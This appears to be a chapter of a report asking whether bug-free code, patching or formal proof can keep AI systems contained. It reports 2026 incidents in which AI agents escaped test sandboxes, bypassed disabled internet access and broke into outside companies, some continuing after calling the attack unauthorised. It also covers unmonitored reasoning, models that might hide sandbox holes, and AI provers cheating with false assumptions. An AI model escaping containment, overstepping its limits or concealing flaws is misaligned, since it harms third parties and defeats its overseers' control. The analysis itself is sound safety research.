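Developers test their models' hacking ability by having them attack practice targets, usually in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of such a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the escape to previously unknown vulnerabilities in software that the models could reach from inside the sandbox.

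This case comes closest to Yampolskiy's argument. A capable system found bugs that nobody responsible for the software knew about, and used them to get past a limit that people had set. Without those bugs, the models couldn't have taken the route they did. But the loss of control wasn't permanent, since OpenAI was able to stop the evaluation runs and quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible.

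Gaps in monitoring and missed warnings contributed to the breach, as did bugs. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company overlooked or failed to act on several earlier signs. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw forbidden internet access as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating with one another. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs came on 19 July,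 eight days after the agents started running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers also found incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and the company later found a fourth incident. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration that left the test environments connected to the internet. In a later assessment, it says it believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Bug-free code in those environments would not have prevented the incidents, because the models didn't need a software bug to get out.

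In August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had broken into another company during testing, after the testing company Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) likewise attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, according to a report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The report says that Google confirmed the incidents, but it does not give their cause.

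Irregular was also the testing company in the incidents that Anthropic and Google disclosed. This was roughly a common-cause failure across companies, because the developers had separate models and staff but relied on the same contractor's test environments for part of their protection.

The Amazon outage described earlier is a similar case that occurred outside testing. If Amazon's diagnosis is right, the agent's permissions were too broad, and bug-free software would have enforced them in the same way.

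### Whether anyone had given the agents proper limits

A sympathetic reading of the 2026 incidents is that the agents did what people asked and nobody told them where to stop. Anthropic's first account largely took this view. The company's instructions told Claude to break into a practice target but never listed which systems were in scope, and they wrongly said the environment had no internet access. Anthropic called the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of alignment, and thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the instructions had defined the scope.

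Some experimental evidence supports this. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt.

But missing instructions can't fully explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had disabled internet access and communication between agents in many of these environments, and the agents got around both restrictions. Some wrote that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. The agents were at least able to recognise the boundary without a list of forbidden targets.

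Anthropic has since revised its account. In July it said that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because it believed they were simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 had ignored considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When investigators reran parts of the transcript with that evidence made clearer, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the conduct as misaligned and names two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

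Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents, including an exercise whose only solution lay outside its stated scope. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it is unclear how far the figures apply to real systems. Still, the results suggest that a clearer instruction would not have stopped every model.

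OpenAI points to persistence as another cause. The evaluation contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents that caused most of the trouble were largely stuck on problems that may have had no legitimate solution, and they rarely gave up.

Clearer limits would therefore probably have prevented some of the incidents and made others less likely. But fixing every bug in the harness would neither have supplied the missing instructions nor removed the models' willingness to attack strangers, so the argument about bugs depends little on how much blame falls on each.

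### What such a sample can show

We cannot tell from these cases what share of control failures comes from bugs. People remember the 737 MAX because it crashed, and nobody keeps a comparable list of the flights, treatments and training runs in which a bug did no harm. Some failures are probably missing from the record too. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

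Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six that had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The fourth incident, from January, was in transcripts that this search had not covered, and Anthropic found it in August. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The rate is a poor guide to future models or other environments, because it depended on which tests happened to have an open connection and on what the models did once they found it.

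The companies involved also supplied most of the stated causes. A developer may prefer to report a contractor's wrong setting rather than a reckless model, and even an honest first diagnosis can be wrong, as AECL's was. Anthropic changed its view of the models' conduct within about two months, although it still says they could reach the internet because of a misconfiguration.

Even a few cases can refute a claim about all cases. People kept control despite a serious fault in the cases of the Therac-20 and Petrov's false alarm, but lost it with the 737 MAX and in the misconfigured tests, where the code did what its designers intended. The strict claim about superintelligence remains untested, because no system in these cases was nearly that capable. But the Hugging Face breach directly supports one of its premises by showing that AI systems can already find unknown bugs in the software meant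 to contain them.

| Case | Class of cause | Would bug-free code have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Bugs, with no hardware interlocks to catch them | Yes, for the overdoses that came from the known bugs |
| GPT-2 fine-tuning, 2019 | Bug in the training code | Yes |
| Reasoning exposed in training, reported by Anthropic in 2026 | Technical error in training environments | Yes, though its effect on the model is unknown |
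| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Unknown vulnerabilities, with monitoring absent and warnings missed | Yes, for the route they took |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Specification error | Probably not |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Sunlight mistaken for missile launches | No, because Petrov overrode the system |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Misconfiguration | No |
| Meta's test incident, 2026 | Misconfiguration | No |
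| Amazon's coding agent | Over-broad permission | No, on Amazon's account |
| Google's test incidents, 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |

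## Whether testing and patching can make software free of bugs

Correct code would have prevented some of the failures above. Developers mostly try to achieve it by testing a program before release and *patching* it afterwards, which means issuing a corrected version when someone finds a fault. Except in very small programs, these methods can't show that no bugs remain, but they can make the remaining bugs fewer and harder to find. AI has recently made both methods much more powerful.

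### What a passed test establishes

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the specification requires. If they differ, the program has a bug, but a match shows only that the program is right for that input and gives little evidence about others. The firm's permission check goes wrong only at exactly £500, so a tester who tried £200, £499, £501 and £1,200 would miss the bug. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously said around 1970 that testing can show that bugs are present, but not that they are absent.

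The exception is a program so simple that the tester can try every input. Suppose the check reads only the amount, and no payment exceeds £1 million. There are 100 million possible amounts in pence, and a computer that tries a million per second can test them all in 100 seconds. But if the check also considers the previous payment, so that suppliers can't split their bills, the same computer needs about 317 years to try every pair. If it considers the previous two payments, the computer needs about 32 billion years.

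Testers therefore have to choose their inputs, and a programmer who misunderstands a rule is likely to leave the same gap in both the code and the tests. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) discusses writing tests before code and says the most common mistake is leaving out a test. Code reviewers catch some of the bugs that tests miss, but not all of them.

A very good set of tests can make it nearly certain that a program has no bugs. In *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, Lawson describes having an AI agent write its own version of a standard browser feature. Lawson judged that if the agent's code passed nearly all of the public tests, it was reasonably certain to be free of bugs. But the developers of several browsers had spent years adding unusual cases to those tests, and Lawson says anything similar is out of reach for most companies. A new kind of program,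 such as an agent's harness, has no tests that developers have built up over years.

Testers can also use *fuzzing*, in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of strange inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs that people would never think to test for, but it reaches some parts of a program much better than others. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists a Firefox bug that fuzzers missed for years. It appeared only when a web page had a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed the space for a number, much as the counter in the Therac-25 did on every 256th pass.

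### How long the testing would have to last

Testers who can't try every input can still estimate how often a program fails. Suppose it runs for n hours in realistic conditions without failing. If its true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of such a clean run is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that the evidence leaves open at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

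This gives λn ≈ 3, so the failure rate is below about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the *rule of three*. A thousand hours without a failure support the claim that the rate is below about one failure in 333 hours.

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish rates this low. They also found that statistical models that extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer during debugging don't avoid the problem.

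Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if assessors start with no strong opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Assessors could justify a far stronger claim only if they had believed nearly as much before the tests began.

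Keeping control for a century with 99% probability, as calculated earlier, requires a yearly risk of about one in 10,000. Supporting that figure takes about 30,000 years of running without a failure. A company could collect those years by running 30,000 copies of a harness for one year. But if all 30,000 copies are in real use, and losing control of any one would be a disaster, the one-in-10,000 limit applies to the whole fleet. Each copy adds a chance to fail as well as evidence, so one year without a failure shows only that the fleet fails less than about three times a year.

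The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they don't if an opponent is looking for the fault. It assumes too that the program stays the same, but a patched program is a different program, so strictly speaking the count of clean hours starts again after each patch. Engineers carry some confidence over from one version to the next, but the rule gives no way to calculate how much they should.

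### New bugs against removed bugs

A simple model shows what patching can achieve over time. Suppose developers add *a* new bugs to a program each month, and find and remove a share *r* of the bugs it had at the start of the month. If it had S bugs at the start, it has S + a − rS at the end. The number stops changing when the developers remove as many bugs as they add, which happens at

S = a / r

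If a program gains 100 new bugs a month, and testing and patching remove 10% of its existing bugs each month, the total settles at 1,000. If better tools raise the monthly share removed to 50%, the total falls to 200. If AI also triples the number of new bugs, the total settles at 600, which is still fewer than 1,000.

The change from 10% to 50% would look like this, with new bugs still at 100 a month:

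| Month | Bugs at the start | Bugs fixed | Bugs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| First | 1,000 | 500 | 600 |
| Second | 600 | 300 | 400 |
| Third | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Fourth | 300 | 150 | 250 |
| Eventually | 200 | 100 | 200 |

The monthly number of fixes jumps to 500 and then returns to 100, although the program now has a fifth as many bugs as before. In the long run developers fix as many bugs as they add, however good they are at finding them. The number of fixes is therefore a poor measure of how many bugs remain. Once it settles, it indicates how many new bugs developers are adding, and if AI had tripled that number, it would settle at 300.

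In this model, the number of bugs approaches zero only if developers stop adding them. If they kept removing half the remaining bugs each month and made no other changes to the program, 1,000 bugs would fall below one in ten months. At 10% a month, it would take about five and a half years.

The model is optimistic in two ways. The share of bugs removed probably falls over time, because people and tools find the easy bugs first. Fixes can also introduce new bugs, and if one fix in five did so, the program would settle at 250 bugs instead of 200. Lawson warns that AI agents make this worse by adding a special case for each bug until the code is a mess, when a simpler design would have removed the whole group of bugs at once.

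### Whether the bugs run out

Well before AI could find bugs, security researchers disagreed about whether testing and patching could rid software of them. Each fix leaves fewer vulnerabilities for an attacker if a program has a limited supply, but hardly helps if the supply is practically endless. Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested the question in *Milk or Wine*, named for whether software gets worse or better with age. They studied 15 releases, spanning seven and a half years, of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security.

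People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time. Of these, 62% had been in the code since the first release studied, and the rest arrived with newer code. Finding half of the older vulnerabilities took more than two and a half years. Reports of them slowed from about one every 20 days to about one every 42, so the old code was improving. But Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found only about two-thirds of the old code's vulnerabilities by the end. Their estimate relied on the pattern of past discoveries, so it could not account for a new tool that finds bugs people had consistently missed.

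In 2026 developers got such a tool. Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025, and fixed 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. (A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers can use before its developer has a fix.) Mozilla rated 180 of these bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One bug that AI models found in this period was 15 years old, and another was 20.

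From this experience Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that developers will soon be able to find them all. Its main reason is that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it has seen. Firefox has a modular design meant to let people reason about it, so Mozilla doesn't expect future models to uncover kinds of bug that people can't understand. Attackers used to have an advantage because a team could spend months finding one bug that automated tools had missed. That advantage shrinks if machines can find all such bugs with little effort.

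Commenters on LWN's *Firefox* (2026) objected that Mozilla had not said how many false reports its engineers had to discard and had not run older models under the same conditions for comparison. These objections concern how much credit Mythos deserves, but they don't cast doubt on the 271 bugs, which Mozilla's engineers examined and fixed.

The claim that the defects are finite is nearly trivial for one fixed version of Firefox, because a finite program can have only a finite number of faults. The harder claim is that developers can find them all, and Mozilla acknowledged in its second post that they had not yet done so. According to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*, a newer OpenAI model later found 81 serious vulnerabilities in Firefox, even though several generations of leading models had already examined the code. It also showed that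 30 known problems were worse than engineers had thought.

Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities (Tamindir, *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, 2026). Firefox 160, released two weeks later, fixed almost 100 more. The combined total is far above the monthly figure for 2025. It is hard to compare with April's, because the Firefox team used to group many internally found bugs under one public entry and now gives each memory-safety bug its own. Braun and Kerschbaumer add in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that such entries alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to publish one for every bug they find themselves.

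Microsoft's figures have risen even more steeply. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company had fixed more than 5,100 vulnerabilities that year by November, compared with an average of around 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find them. Its monthly release fixed about 570 vulnerabilities in July and about 972 in September. Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, gives 1,413 for October and 1,094 for November. IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026) gives a higher November total of 1,235 because it includes 142 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Edge browser.

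In September, before the October peak, Schneier (2026) predicted that the numbers would keep rising as AI improved and then fall as it ran out of vulnerabilities to find, but added that nobody knew how high they would go or how fast they would drop. The table above shows the same rise and fall, and November's lower figure would fit it, but a single month proves very little. A return to about 100 a month would suggest either that developers were adding few new vulnerabilities or that AI had stopped finding the ones that remained, and the count alone wouldn't show which.

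Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* draws the opposite lesson from the same 423 bugs. Like Yampolskiy, Galois says that attackers need only one good bug, and it adds that AI has made attacks cheaper and easier. It argues that developers will lose a race between bug-finding models and should instead prove critical software correct. Galois sells formal verification, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, just as Mozilla has an interest in showing that Firefox is getting safer.

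Galois is right that the 423 bugs show how much testing had missed in one of the most heavily tested programs. Its claim that one bug is enough is weaker. Mozilla says that a single serious bug usually doesn't let an attacker take over Firefox, because each website runs in its own sandbox and the attacker must combine several bugs to get out. Every fix can break such a combination. Galois's claim fits a simple permission check better, since one bug there can release a payment on its own.

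Most vulnerabilities also seem to go unused. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that companies had catalogued some 95,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, while the US government had added only 217, or roughly one for every 440, to its list of those that attackers were known to have used. Ordinary criminals choose whatever is easiest and most profitable, so the ratio is less reassuring about a very capable AI system, which might use a bug that no criminal had found worthwhile. Of the exploited vulnerabilities, 44% were in devices at the edge of a network or in tools for managing computers remotely. An agent's harness resembles those tools because it too has privileged access to other systems.

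### Bugs in code that AI writes

AI helps developers remove bugs, but it also writes code, which can add new ones. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), Schneier wrote that programs that AI writes on demand are "generally filled with vulnerabilities". He blames both the models, which learned from large amounts of insecure code, and the users, who often know little about security. He expects models to improve and suggests that software could one day have no easily found vulnerabilities, but he still calls software with none at all "an impossible goal".

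Lawson doesn't see more polished software, even though AI is good at finding bugs, and thinks there may just be more poor software. Lawson says agents will find about as many bugs in a complex program as a developer asks for. Developers then have to decide when to stop. Managers often want new features, and someone who prevents a failure gets less credit than someone who repairs one. If a company uses AI to produce three times as many features and accepts the same number of bugs in each, it adds three times as many bugs, which is the case of tripled *a* in the model.

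Seemann is more hopeful and sees no inherent barrier to AI writing and checking software with fewer defects than people produce. But some defects could remain, and they could be serious. Experienced practitioners made these judgements without measured rates of new bugs, so we can't tell from them whether *a* will triple, stay level or fall.

Mozilla qualifies its optimism in a footnote, saying that if AI makes programs too complicated for people to understand, bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as the ability to find them improves. Its argument relied on the fact that people designed Firefox so they could reason about it. Code that an agent writes and nobody reads may lack that quality.

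Fixing bugs also takes time from other work. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that Firefox's team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing vulnerabilities, up from about 10% a year earlier. Mozilla had more than 100 people contributing code to the effort in the spring. A small company that sells a harness may find bugs just as cheaply but have far fewer people to fix them.

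### From a published fix to a safer computer

A fix protects a computer only once someone installs it. Until then, publishing the fix can put the computer at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the bug. AI is good at this. Otto reports that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme, told readers in November that AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding new bugs in programs whose source code is secret. Schneier expects attackers to have a working attack as soon as an update appears, and says the time available for patching has shrunk to "immediately".

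Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* describes a laboratory test of this danger. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI gave the model GLM 5.3 the information available when various versions of Firefox came out and asked it to build attacks. They compromised six versions by combining several flaws. Mozilla plans to reduce the risk by staggering some fixes, so that an attacker doesn't learn about holes in one layer of the browser and the next at the same time.

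The number of published bugs still open on a firm's computers depends on how many fixes developers publish and how long the firm takes to install them. If developers publish 100 fixes a month and the firm takes half a month to install each, about 50 published bugs are open at any time. In the first month of the clean-up in the table, when developers publish 500 fixes, about 250 are open. Better bug-finding can therefore leave slow firms more exposed for a while, even as the total number of bugs falls. Published bugs are also more dangerous than the same number of unknown bugs, because attackers can learn from each fix where to look.

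Developers are trying to shorten the delay. Mozilla has released Firefox more often since September, and Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that Chrome uses AI to automate finding, sorting and patching vulnerabilities. But Schneier notes that large organisations test updates before installing them, because an update can break other software, and that some older devices can't receive updates at all. 何 reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that companies could suffer more outages if they mishandle the many vulnerabilities that AI finds.

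When an agent runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can install a fix without waiting for customers, but still depends on other companies for the operating system and much of the software underneath. If the agent runs on the bookkeeper's own computer, the firm must install the fix. It may also need to close sessions that are already running, as with the desktop agent that kept permissions after they were withdrawn.

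### What patching can promise

How well patching protects the software around an AI system depends on whether the developer or an opponent is better at finding bugs. If a developer searches its harness and sandbox with the best available model and fixes everything the model finds, an opponent with the same model will probably find little. An opponent with a better model may find more, as OpenAI's newer model did in Firefox. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used vulnerabilities that had no patch, so installing updates faster would not have blocked their route, but finding those vulnerabilities first might have.

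A new and more capable model may also be the best bug-finder available to the developer trying to contain it. The developer could ask the model to search its own sandbox for holes before release, but a misaligned model might not report everything it found. Older models may be easier to trust, but they could miss bugs that the new one can find.

Patching works best on small programs that seldom change. A permission check of a few hundred lines could well reach zero bugs after careful review, although its developers couldn't confirm this by testing alone. An operating system or a browser has millions of lines and gains new ones every month, so its developers are unlikely to remove every bug. Developers can depend less on such programs by using less code in the sandbox's defences. In September Schneier quoted a tester who concluded that an ordinary *virtual machine*, a simulated computer often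 used as a sandbox, exposes too much code to contain an agent skilled at hacking. Even harmless features, such as support for a display, gave the agent more code to attack.

A design change can also remove many bugs at once. After receiving several reports of attacks that escaped Firefox's sandbox in the same general way, its engineers changed the design to block that method entirely, instead of fixing each bug separately. When they later used AI models to search for escapes, Mozilla found in the logs that many attempts had failed because of this change.

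The strict claim requires removing every bug, and patching can't do that while developers keep changing the software. Patching can do much more for the few programs that the core claim covers. The company that makes the bookkeeper's harness could reasonably promise to fix every bug its best tools find, and to install each fix within a day on the computers it runs. But it would have to test every possible input or prove the code correct before it could promise that no bug will ever let a payment of £500 or more get past the check.

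## Whether mathematical proof can make software free of bugs

A single formal proof can cover every input to a program, which testing can't do. Engineers have verified an operating system kernel, a compiler and other demanding programs, and AI has recently made proofs much easier to write. But a proof shows only that software meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Most faults later found in verified software have been in the specification, in the assumptions, or in code that the proof didn't cover.

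### From a specification to a checked proof

Verification starts with a specification in a formal language. Someone writes a program, and then a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof is a chain of small steps, each of which must follow from an axiom or an earlier step by a fixed rule. A *proof checker* rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to let an untrusted AI write proofs relies on this check. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, likewise considers writing proofs one of the best uses for a language model, because if the model invents nonsense, the check rejects it and the model has to try again.

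In interactive tools such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq, a person or an AI writes out the proof. In more automatic tools such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds hints to the code, and a separate program called a solver searches for the proof. This can save a lot of work, but the programmer has few options if the solver can't find a proof.

### A gate for approved payments

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm lets its agent pay only the bank accounts on an approved list. A small program, the gate, compares each requested account with the entries on the list, one at a time. It passes the request as soon as it finds a match, and refuses if it reaches the end without one. The firm wants to prove this theorem:

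For every account *a* and every list *L*, if gate(*a*, *L*) = pass, then *a* is in *L*.

The proof has two steps. First, the theorem holds for an empty list, because the gate finds no match and refuses everything. Second, if the theorem holds for every list of n entries, it also holds for every list of n + 1. If the first entry matches, the gate passes the request, and the account is on the list. If it doesn't match, the gate does what it would do with a list of only the remaining n entries, and we have assumed that the theorem holds for that list. Repeating the second step from the empty list proves the theorem for lists of one entry, two entries and so on.

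If the programmer had compared only the first six digits of each account number, the second step would fail, because two different accounts can start with the same six digits.

A gate that refused every payment would also satisfy the theorem, so the firm should prove too that the gate passes every account on the list. Together, the two theorems determine what the gate does with every request, and code that satisfies both has no bugs relative to them.

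Suppose a fraudster writes to the firm, posing as a regular supplier with new bank details, and a clerk adds the fraudster's account to the list. The agent asks to pay £40,000 to that account, and the gate passes the request. The theorem is still true, because the account is on the list and the theorem doesn't depend on who owns it. The theorem doesn't limit amounts either, so the agent could pay an honest supplier a hundred times too much. It also covers only requests that reach the gate, so it gives no protection if the agent can pay through the bank's website instead.

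The firm could add a limit on amounts, or prove that no other program holds the bank credentials. Each addition would close a gap, but only one that somebody had thought of. In *Return of the Theorem*, the computer scientist Meijer (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, that no action by an agent should run until a solver has proved it safe. But the rules that define "safe" could be as incomplete as the firm's list.

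### The cost of verifying seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. A microkernel keeps as little code as possible in the kernel and runs the rest of the operating system, including most device drivers, as ordinary programs with fewer privileges.

*seL4*, its developers' paper, describes three layers: an abstract specification of what the kernel does, a more detailed description of how it does it, and the C code. The team proved that the middle layer does only what the top layer allows, and that the C code does only what the middle layer allows, so the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

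The proof assumes nothing about the programs that run on top of the kernel. In the proof's model, they can change any memory they have access to, in any way, so the proof covers correct, buggy and malicious programs. It therefore doesn't depend on whether an AI agent running on seL4 is aligned or how clever it is.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on reusable tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives 25 person-years for the entire project, including design and programming. The proof exposed 144 bugs in the C code, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had already found. An earlier stage had led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, and about half of them involved mistakes in the design or algorithms.

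Kleppmann calculates the effort as half a person-day per line of code. The table scales this up naively, alongside the developers' lower estimate of six person-years for the proof of a second, similar kernel.

| Program | Lines of code | Person-years at seL4's cost | Person-years at the expected second-kernel cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission check | 300 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| seL4 | 8,700 | 20 | 6 |
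| A larger program | 1 million | 2,300 | 690 |
| The Linux kernel | about 40 million | 92,000 | 28,000 |

The Linux figure is too high in one respect, because most of those lines support hardware that a given computer doesn't have, but it is probably too low in others. When the seL4 team added major features, it had to show that each new property held across the whole kernel, so the effort per line may well rise with size. The original proof also covered only a single processor, while Linux runs on many at once.

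Changes to verified software also have to be verified. Adding one simple, independent feature to seL4 took a day to design and program, and less than a week to verify. But a change to the way programs exchange messages, which affected less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to verify again. Repeating work on that scale would be hard for software that changes as often as Linux, which has a new release every two or three months.

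### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann explains that developers have verified so little software because, for most programs, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them, and users bear much of the cost of the bugs. He predicts that AI will make proofs so much cheaper that verification becomes mainstream.

Early evidence came from short programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proof. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and models did worse as their solutions got longer. But models improved quickly on an older set of 782 tasks that supplied the code, where the best single model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

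By 2026 AI was proving properties of much larger programs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general coding agent, given whole lemmas to prove in Coq, got better results than specialised proof systems. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes how the researcher Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety check for Move, a language for financial contracts. The 39,000-line result took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new ideas, while Claude handled repairs and routine cases.

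That is four to five times faster, but at that rate the Linux figure in the table would still be about 20,000 person-years. The saving could be much larger if AI needed hardly any human help, as seems to have been the case with lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, announced the project in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude, with no special training in proofs, rewrote the library in Lean, ran the existing tests, and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. De Moura concedes that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system.

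*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because its programs have many interdependent parts. It contains 43 real software projects converted into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. One specification, for example, requires every new bank account to have a balance of zero. The best agent wrote code and proofs that met every specification for 27 of the projects. No agent could complete ten of the projects, even when given the code and asked only for the proofs. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a shared library of lemmas.

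An AI can also cheat, so a proof checker's acceptance isn't quite enough. A proof that is allowed to assume something false can prove anything, and some proof languages let a programmer add assumptions or leave steps blank. The vericoding researchers had to block such tricks. Ye and colleagues rejected proofs that relied on assumptions the agent had added, and stopped agents from editing the specifications. Anyone who accepts a proof from an untrusted AI must therefore confirm which theorem it proves and what it assumes.

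### Faults in verified software

CompCert is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions, with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C code. They spent about six CPU-years on CompCert, according to the seL4 project. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation. They had found errors in earlier versions, but in parts that the proof didn't cover.

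Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reported a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols.

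Lean-zip went through a similar test in 2026. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in which Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on strange inputs, without knowing that the code had been proved correct. Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but found one in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. It also found that a small file labeled as containing an enormous amount of data could crash lean-zip's archive reader, a part of the program that nobody had proved anything about.

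The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional bug in its verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every kind of code that the proof doesn't cover. This is the project's own account, but it agrees with what outside researchers found in the other systems.

A hardware flaw can make a program insecure even if its code has been proved correct. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. Another program can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses and work out secrets, such as the key that signs payment approvals. A proof that the signing program computes the right answers would still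 hold, but it would not rule out this leak.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* excludes leaks through timing from the kernel's proof that secrets stay secret. It also assumes that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct, and that the code that starts the kernel has set it up properly. The original proof assumed a correct compiler too, but on some processors a further proof now covers the machine code directly.

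These assumptions are much easier to review than the whole kernel. But an opponent can read them too, and a capable agent trying to escape would concentrate on whatever the proof left out. The lack of bugs in the verified code would therefore reassure us less about such an agent than about ordinary accidents.

### Whether the specification says what people want

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the specification becomes the harder part. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured this on 500 real requests to fix or improve existing software. They built a formal specification for each request, checked it against the known correct fix, and then tested Claude Opus 4.8.

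Around a quarter of the model's fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct formal specification, the share of requests it resolved rose from 85% to 95%. But when the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Language models did much of the auditing, so the 56% is uncertain. The specifications that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. Similarly, if the gate's specification required only that it pass no unlisted account, a gate that refused every account would satisfy it.

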